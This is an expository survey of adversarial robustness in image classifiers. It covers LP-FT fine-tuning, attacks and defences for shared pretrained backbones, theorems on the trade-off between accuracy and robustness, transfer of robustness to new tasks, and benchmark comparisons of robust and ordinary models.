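Kumar and colleagues' remedy, LP-FT, is to train the head by linear probing and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, linear probing sets $v$ to 1, which brings the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning will still change them, but starting with a good head should make the changes smaller. They proved that LP-FT avoids the problem when the features are perfect, and relied on experiments for imperfect ones.

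They trained on six datasets and tested on ten distribution shifts, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Data like the training set | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gains from LP-FT varied widely. For models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.7%. For models trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe, it raised accuracy from 32.0% to 36.8%, barely above linear probing at 36.6%. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the two test sets that closely replicated the training data. It was also more accurate when the researchers used a weaker backbone, as their theory predicted.

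The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a set of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning moved them about 13% further for images like the training data than for shifted ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both sets of features roughly a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning.

Later tests of LP-FT are mixed. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) tested it on CLIP, whose language component can supply a ready-made head from phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The models were fine-tuned on photographs and tested on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. LP-FT averaged 46.0% accuracy, compared with 53.0% for fine-tuning from a head initialized to zero and 54.7% from the text-based head. CLIP without any fine-tuning scored 58.3%. LP-FT moved the features less, but this was not enough to preserve accuracy under shift. Contrary to the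 theory, full fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images at least as far as those of images like the training data.

Training settings may explain part of the disagreement, because a stronger fine-tuning baseline leaves less room for LP-FT to improve accuracy. Both groups fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same size on ImageNet and tested it on the same four shifted sets. Full fine-tuning averaged about 48% for Kumar and colleagues, while Nam and colleagues got 55.6% even with a head initialized to zero.

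Li and colleagues adapted a backbone to one style of image and tested it on others. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Linear probing may have done badly because the backbone's features did not suit styles such as quick drawings, in which case Kumar and colleagues' theory would not favour it.

In Boursier and Flammarion's simplified network, LP-FT only delays the distortion of the backbone's features. The new task requires a feature that the backbone lacks, so linear probing compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. Once fine-tuning learns the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the backbone changes with them. In their simulations, LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Using a much lower learning rate for the backbone preserved the features much better,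 as did penalizing its weights for moving away from their starting values. Both methods took more passes through the data.

Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the setting:

- *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that LP-FT consistently beat other ways of adapting a shared model to each participant's data.
- *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) describes it as generally ineffective for large vision models when data for the new task are scarce.
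- *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) gives a case where the best results came from stopping linear probing before it had finished.
- *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) finds that linear probing enlarges the head's weights, which helps to preserve the features but can make the model's confidence less reliable. Rescaling the output scores corrects this.

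Developers can also average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) lists this method, called WiSE-FT, alongside LP-FT.

Hua and colleagues adapted LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) to adversarial robustness. They start with an adversarially pre-trained backbone, train the head on adversarial images, and then continue with adversarial fine-tuning. This takes longer than fine-tuning from a random head because it involves two rounds of adversarial training. Training the head on unaltered images instead saves most of the extra time but loses some robustness.

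### Attacks prepared on a shared backbone

Reusing a public backbone also helps attackers, who can download it and look for small changes to an image that disrupt its features. Those changes may then fool many models built on it. These attackers have the target's actual backbone, so they don't have to work with a substitute for the target, as in the transfer attacks described earlier.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied this threat in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*. Their attacker knows the public backbone but not the victim's task or data, and may change each colour value by up to 10/255. The defender can't control pre-training but can fine-tune the backbone and add other components.

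Their defence, ZePAD, combines three backbones, each with its own head. The defender takes two public backbones that were pre-trained with different methods and adversarially fine-tunes them, hoping that one altered image will not fool both. The defender trains the third locally on unaltered images only, to protect clean accuracy. ZePAD then averages the three outputs, giving more weight to confident ones. A head's weight is proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, where $m$ is the highest probability it assigns to any label, so a head that is 90% confident counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident.

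The main tests used an attack called AdvEncoder on eleven public backbones. The attacker knew one of the two public backbones in each defended model. Average accuracies on three of the combinations were:

| Pre-training data and new task | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | ZePAD, clean | ZePAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 22.41% | 93.57% | 78.27% |
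| CIFAR-10, then STL | 82.63% | 52.03% | 82.51% | 73.13% |
| ImageNet, then traffic signs | 70.10% | 14.22% | 94.33% | 70.09% |

The undefended results show that an attacker can do serious damage without knowing the task. The large rise in clean accuracy on traffic signs probably comes from ZePAD's third backbone, which trains on the new task's images. In a test on animal photographs, removing that backbone lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended model.

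Lei and colleagues also wanted one round of adversarial fine-tuning to serve many tasks. With backbones pre-trained and adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ZePAD scored 55.00% on attacked images of traffic signs, compared with 17.22% for undefended models. Adversarial fine-tuning on the traffic signs themselves raised the score to 74.93%, about 20 points higher than reusing the CIFAR-10 defence.

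The "zero-sacrifice" label overstates the results. When the attacker knew both public backbones, ZePAD kept 80.05% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but its average clean accuracy was 92.87%, compared with 94.81% for the undefended models. For one pair of backbones, clean accuracy fell by more than six points. ZePAD also took about 30% more time per image, used more than twice the memory, and required training three backbones.

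Lei and colleagues call this last test white-box, but the attacker still lacks the locally trained backbone. They report no attack designed against all three backbones and the weighting rule together, so their figures measure resistance to attacks prepared on public backbones. An attacker who knew the whole defence might do much better.

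## What the theorems say about lost accuracy and inherited robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Much of the argument rests on theorems about simplified tasks, where researchers choose the distribution of inputs and labels so they can calculate the best result any classifier could achieve. Fewer theorems address inheritance, meaning how much of its robustness a backbone keeps when a developer adapts it to a new task.

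### A task in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

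The strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, which is at least one half. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label. One weak feature alone is almost useless because $\eta$ is so small.

Together, the weak features are very informative. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

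An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This shifts each feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, as if the label were the opposite one. The sign of the weak features' average then matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$ is at most

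$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To derive the bound, let $e_A$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $e_D$ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The clean error is then

$$p\,e_A+(1-p)\,e_D\le\delta.$$

Now take an attacked input whose label and strong feature are both +1. Its weak features follow the distribution for −1, so it looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 and a disagreeing strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get the unaltered one wrong, which happens at the rate $e_D$. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a disagreeing strong feature right at the rate $e_A$. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

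$$p\,e_D+(1-p)\,e_A.$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,e_D+\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,e_A$. Because $p$ is at least one half, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. It is also at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, so the accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$.

With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. If its errors all fall on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label, it gets 20% of those inputs wrong, and its accuracy under the attack is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under the attack.

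More data can't help here, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution. The conflict depends on the two conditions. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy, and if the attacker's budget were below $\eta$, the attacker could not flip the sign of the weak features' mean.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this task, the features a linear classifier uses depend on the training method. With $\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le 0.975$, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of $p$. As in the earlier linear example, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight because their average agreement with the label, $\eta$, is less than ε.

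### Robust learning can need more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more examples than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied inputs with $d$ values that scatter around a centre $y\theta$, where $y$ is the label and $\theta$ is a vector the learner doesn't know. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1. The random noise in each input value has a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, which is much larger than 1 when $d$ is large.

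One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with a clean error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a new input the correct parts add up to a margin of about $d$, while the noise largely cancels.

As before, an attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of that sum comes from noise, so the loss is roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$ and reduces the attacker's gain to about $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. Keeping this below $d$ takes about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples. Since σ² is of the order of $\sqrt d$, the requirement is

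$$n\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets up to ¼, a constant multiple of this number is enough for a robust error of 1%. They also proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, hardly better than always giving the same label. At a fixed budget, quadrupling the number of input values roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

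In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker has the same training examples as the learner and uses them to estimate $\theta$. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker subtracts the estimate from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. Based on the training examples, both classes then appear to have the same centre, so no learning algorithm can do better than guessing.

The extra data requirement depends strongly on the type of input. In a second task, every input value was +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still needed many more examples to be robust. But rounding each altered value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and with this step one example was again enough. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

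### Does an accurate, robust classifier exist for photographs?

Tsipras and colleagues assumed a task for which no classifier is both accurate and robust, but such a classifier may exist for photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, called a distribution *r*-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They proved that every such distribution has a classifier with perfect accuracy against changes of up to $r$.

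Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Classes are at least $2r$ apart, so if an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, the input is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, and its label can't change.

They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones.

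| Dataset | Usual budget (ε) | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All four datasets pass. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

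That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem concerns every image the distribution could produce and the measurements cover only a sample. Two images are far apart under ℓ∞ if they differ greatly in a single pixel, so a sample of high-dimensional inputs passes this test easily. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass, even though no classifier for that task is both very accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels almost certainly differ by more than 2.8 in at least one feature, and the test requires only 0.12.

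Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Tsipras and colleagues' task also weakens this argument, because its conflict between accuracy and robustness doesn't come from close pairs that would appear in a sample.

Another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people label photographs accurately and don't notice such small changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models also use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could match people and still be less accurate than the best ordinary model.

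The existence of a robust classifier also doesn't guarantee that a learner can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a theorem, "No Free Robustness", about a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In every task, one input value reveals the label, so a learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy with a linear classifier. Learning that linear classifier doesn't help it find the robust one, which may need much more data.

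Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of the training images under a 10-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. For a network trained with TRADES, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. It recovered very little of the lost clean accuracy, which rose from 84.5% to 84.7%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary network.

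### Is the classifier too simple?

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that the loss of accuracy could come from the kind of classifier used, even if the task allows both accuracy and robustness. In Nakkiran's example, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. A linear classifier that takes the sign of the sum of 20,000 such values is right more than 99% of the time.

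The average value leans towards the label by only 0.02, so an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 easily reverses the total. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error in this task. For linear classifiers that simply add up some of the values, there is a constant γ such that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1.$$

A linear classifier that adds up more values is more accurate but easier to attack. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding removes this tradeoff, but the classifier is then no longer linear.

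Rounding is a small addition, so Nakkiran built another task in which robustness is exponentially harder. Each input contains a random string of bits $z$, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that takes exponential time to compute. The input also contains one extra value, $\varepsilon g(z)$, from which an ordinary classifier can read the label and be right every time. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to compute $g(z)$ from $z$.

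Nakkiran admits that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect. Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs larger networks partly supports this idea. However, Yang and colleagues' network was large enough to withstand attacks on 93% of its training images, so a lack of capacity can't by itself explain why it failed on most test images. A function robust on new images might still be more complex than one robust only on the training set.

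### Finite data and unlabelled images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues objected to both explanations in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They argued that the task allows both accuracy and robustness, since people achieve both, and that deep networks are not too simple, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. They argued instead that adversarial training loses accuracy because the training set is finite.

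Adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse. Suppose each input has three values and the correct output is their weighted sum, with weights (1, 0, 1). The training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

With a second training input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0. If the test inputs have mean zero and a variance of 1 in the first value and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 (0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10).

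The altered images in adversarial training can do the same kind of damage. In the linear model, this can't happen if the training inputs cover every direction or if all directions vary equally.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a similar example in which the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training on a few points produces a straight line that is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to flatten the curve around each training point, which makes it inaccurate where there are no data. More points would fix this, and they don't need human labels because the straight line already predicts their values well.

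This is the idea behind robust self-training, which *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. The developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label the extra images, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. The robust model thus learns from the accurate ordinary model's predictions where labelled data are scarce.

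Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression when the outputs contain no noise, the attacker's changes never alter the correct output, and unlabelled data is unlimited. The resulting model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the weak features carry real information that an attacker can reverse.

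On CIFAR-10, robust self-training recovered only part of the lost clean accuracy. It raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network scored 95.2% on clean images, or 96.4% when it also trained on the extra images. When both networks trained on the same images, which is the fairest comparison, the robust one was still 4.6 points behind. The extra images may have been too few or too poorly labelled, or part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness may be inherent in the task.

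### How far the decision boundary moves

If classifiers can be as complex as necessary, making them robust should reduce clean accuracy only slightly when the attacker's budget is small. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson worked out the size of this loss for two-class tasks in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with a classifier that has the lowest possible robust error at budget ε.

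Each classifier divides the space of inputs into two regions. Morris and colleagues measured the difference with the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point in one classifier's region lies from the other classifier's matching region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that

$$\text{distance}\le\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

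Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore cuts the limit to a quarter for a smooth boundary, but only to a half for one with corners. Morris and colleagues give examples indicating that neither rate can be improved in general. An earlier result by two of them had a rate of $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For an input the size of a CIFAR image and a budget of 8/255, this is 0.999, so shrinking the budget hardly tightened the limit.

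The proof requires that inputs of both classes be spread continuously over the space and that the difference between the two class densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't meet these requirements, because its strong feature takes only two values. Their theorem also concerns budgets of at least $2\eta$, whereas the new one describes how the difference shrinks as the budget shrinks, so the results are compatible. Morris and colleagues describe the older theorem as covering linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers.

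The new limits are hard to apply to photographs. They concern the position of a boundary, and the effect on clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie near it. The factor $C_1$ also grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR images at a budget of 8/255, $d\varepsilon$ is about 96, while two images can differ by at most 1 in the ℓ∞ measure, so the limit rules nothing out unless the rest of the factor is very small.

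Morris and colleagues also extended the result to finite training sets, but the number of examples has to grow like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-sized inputs, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images. That many are sufficient for the proof and fewer may be enough in practice, but no real dataset comes close to this size.

### What a linear head inherits from its backbone

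In linear probing, the backbone's stability limits how much robustness the new classifier can lose. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Raj and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any backbone $g$, however it was pre-trained. The head multiplies the features $g(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ with one row $W_i$ for each label.

Their adversarial sensitivity score measures how far an attacker can move the features, averaged over $n$ images:

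$$\text{AS}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ \|g(x_k+\delta)-g(x_k)\|_2.$$

If an attacker moves an image's features by a distance $s$, the score for label $i$ changes by at most $\|W_i\|_2\,s$. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{loss under attack}-\text{clean loss}\ \le\ 2\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2\times\text{AS}.$$

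A version for the whole distribution adds a sampling-error term that shrinks as $n$ grows. The sensitivity score needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on images from the new task before training a head.

Nern and colleagues also proved a condition for single images. Suppose the classifier gives an image the label $y$, with a score of $f_y$. The label can't change if the attacker can move the features by no more than

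$$\min_{j\ne y}\ \frac{f_y-f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

For example, if the top two scores are 5 and 3 and the difference between their weight rows has length 2, the features can move a distance of 1 in any direction before the second score can exceed the first.

The tests of both results used two adversarially pre-trained backbones and three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes). In this table, the rise in loss is divided by $2\max_i\|W_i\|_2$, so by the theorem it is at most the sensitivity score.

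| Pre-training data and new task | Rise in loss | Limit (AS) | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, then Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, then Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, then Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
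| ImageNet, then Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The limit held every time, but it was roughly 12 to 55 times larger than the actual rise. The condition for single images was also far from tight. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images met it, while 42.2% withstood the attack. Every image that met the condition withstood the attack. However, the researchers used an attack to estimate how far the features could move, and a better attack might move them further, so meeting the condition doesn't certify that an image is robust.

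The sensitivity score was more useful for identifying tasks where robustness would transfer poorly. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where the new classifiers lost most or all of their robustness. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between ImageNet's photographs and the other datasets' small images, which were enlarged to the same size.

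The theorem also gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. With the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, penalizing large weights reduced $\max_i\|W_i\|_2$ from 4.4 to 2.1 and the unscaled rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46.

These limits assume a frozen backbone. Nern and colleagues found that a score computed beforehand didn't predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes $g$.

### Adapting from clean examples alone

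Nern and colleagues' theorem limits how much robustness is lost but doesn't show that a model can be as robust as possible on a new task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that a model can achieve this in an idealised setting. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can adapt to a new task by in-context learning, in which the user puts labelled examples in the model's input and the weights stay fixed. Kumano studied linear transformers, which use a simplified version of the standard attention mechanism.

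In every task, the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Each task applies a different random rotation to the clouds. The transformer is given $N$ unaltered labelled examples and must label a new input, which an attacker may move by a straight-line distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This limit must be smaller than the length of $\mu$, or the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

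Before the rotation, the most accurate classifier on clean inputs has the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The most robust one has the weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

The number τ grows with the attacker's budget and reduces the weight on directions that are reliable only because they vary little. For example, let $\mu=(1,\,0.1)$, with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the two directions, and let the attacker's budget be 0.51, which makes τ equal to 1:

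| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean inputs | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| Most robust | (0.5, 0.1) | 84.6% | 69.1% |

Kumano proved that one set of transformer weights can nearly match the most robust classifier on every rotated task, with a robust error that exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The transformer needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances in the directions where $\mu$ is not zero, because it builds the robust classifier's weights by repeatedly multiplying by Σ, which it estimates from the examples. The example above needs two layers.

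Adversarial pre-training on many tasks can find such weights, but ordinary pre-training can't, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Kumano also proved that gradual training reaches a robust solution for a two-layer version. An earlier analysis by Kumano and colleagues covered only a single layer and a narrower family of tasks, and it bounded the average margin but didn't give a robust error rate.

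Inheriting robustness doesn't remove its drawbacks. The adversarially pre-trained transformer can lose clean accuracy even with unlimited data, as the table shows. It also needs more examples than an ordinary one to get equally close to its best possible error.

The new tasks are also unusually similar to the old ones. The centres and spread are the same apart from a rotation, which preserves straight-line (ℓ2) distances, so the attacker is equally strong in every task and the same τ always works. This wouldn't hold for an ℓ∞ budget. Moving a backbone from photographs of animals to medical scans changes the data much more than a rotation does.

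### From idealised tasks to deep networks

Tsipras and colleagues' task shows that even unlimited data may not remove the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues' regression example shows that this loss can also occur when the task has no inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Measuring a loss in a deep network is therefore not enough to identify its cause.

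Proofs that a task is hard apply more widely than proofs that a method works. Schmidt and colleagues note that any more complicated distribution that can simulate their task is at least as hard. Nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition, but the argument holds for any distribution that does. The guarantees for robust self-training and linear transformers don't extend similarly, because added complications can invalidate them.

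Linear models also leave out how deep networks learn features. Tsipras and colleagues could test their theory on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. As the theory predicts, adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. A deep network builds its own features during training, so there is no fixed list of features to check. Zhao similarly warns that theories in which a network's features change very slowly may explain why training converges without explaining how the network learns features.

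Larger training sets could help separate the explanations, but existing measurements differ. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and lowered it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 shrank with more data. They discuss a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) that allows for both patterns. Against a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, while against a strong one it remains even with unlimited data. The shrinking loss on CIFAR-10 is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the loss would reach zero.

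## How much accuracy published robust models give up

Theorems can show that robustness may reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss in practice has to be measured on real models. Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary model would be, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the developers gave up 2 points or 10. In July 2026, Bunzel published VanillaBench to supply this comparison for the 186 models on RobustBench's four tracks.

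### The gap to ordinary models

Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of several ordinary models. One had the same architecture, or a similar one. The others came from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and included the most accurate model for each dataset and the median model. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against same architecture | Loss against median model | Loss against best model |
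|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 11.41 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.11 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 24.34 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 9.48 | 17.88 |

Comparing each robust model only with ordinary models available in the year it appeared barely changes the last column, because ordinary models were already very accurate. The best had reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

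Robust models have since narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary models. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary model's accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. The ten most robust models on each track still trail the best ordinary model by about 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

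### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best models also have different architectures and often far more training data. Bunzel tried to correct for this with a second set of references labelled "no extra data", but they are almost the same as the first. The best ImageNet score in both sets is 91.00%, from CoCa. That model was trained on huge outside collections of images and text, so the label is unreliable.

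Comparing models of the same architecture is fairer, but 94 of Bunzel's 184 matches use a different architecture as a proxy. For example, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network common in robustness research, and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. Among exact matches only, the average accuracy losses are 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 4.04 on CIFAR-10 ℓ2, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

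The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points is probably too high. Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 works out at 95.34%, the same figure used for that network on the much easier CIFAR-10. The reference for the related WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%. Using 80.75% for the six unmixed WideResNet-70-16 models would reduce the average loss to about 15.2 points. Some of the paper's captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the average in the tables is 87.49%.

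Even when two networks have the same architecture, comparing their accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because their training data may differ. RobustBench lists one WideResNet-70-16 with 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another with 93.25% and 70.69%. Both used adversarial training, but the second also trained on 50 million synthetic images. Compared with Bunzel's reference of 95.34% clean accuracy for an ordinary network, the first is about 10 points lower and the second about 2. The smaller gap reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the accuracy gained from the extra images, which the ordinary network didn't have. Filtering by RobustBench's extra-data label wouldn't remove this difference, because the label doesn't count synthetic images.

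The ten most robust models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.49% for the whole track. They tend to be newer and larger and to use more data, so the gap doesn't show that robustness improves clean accuracy.

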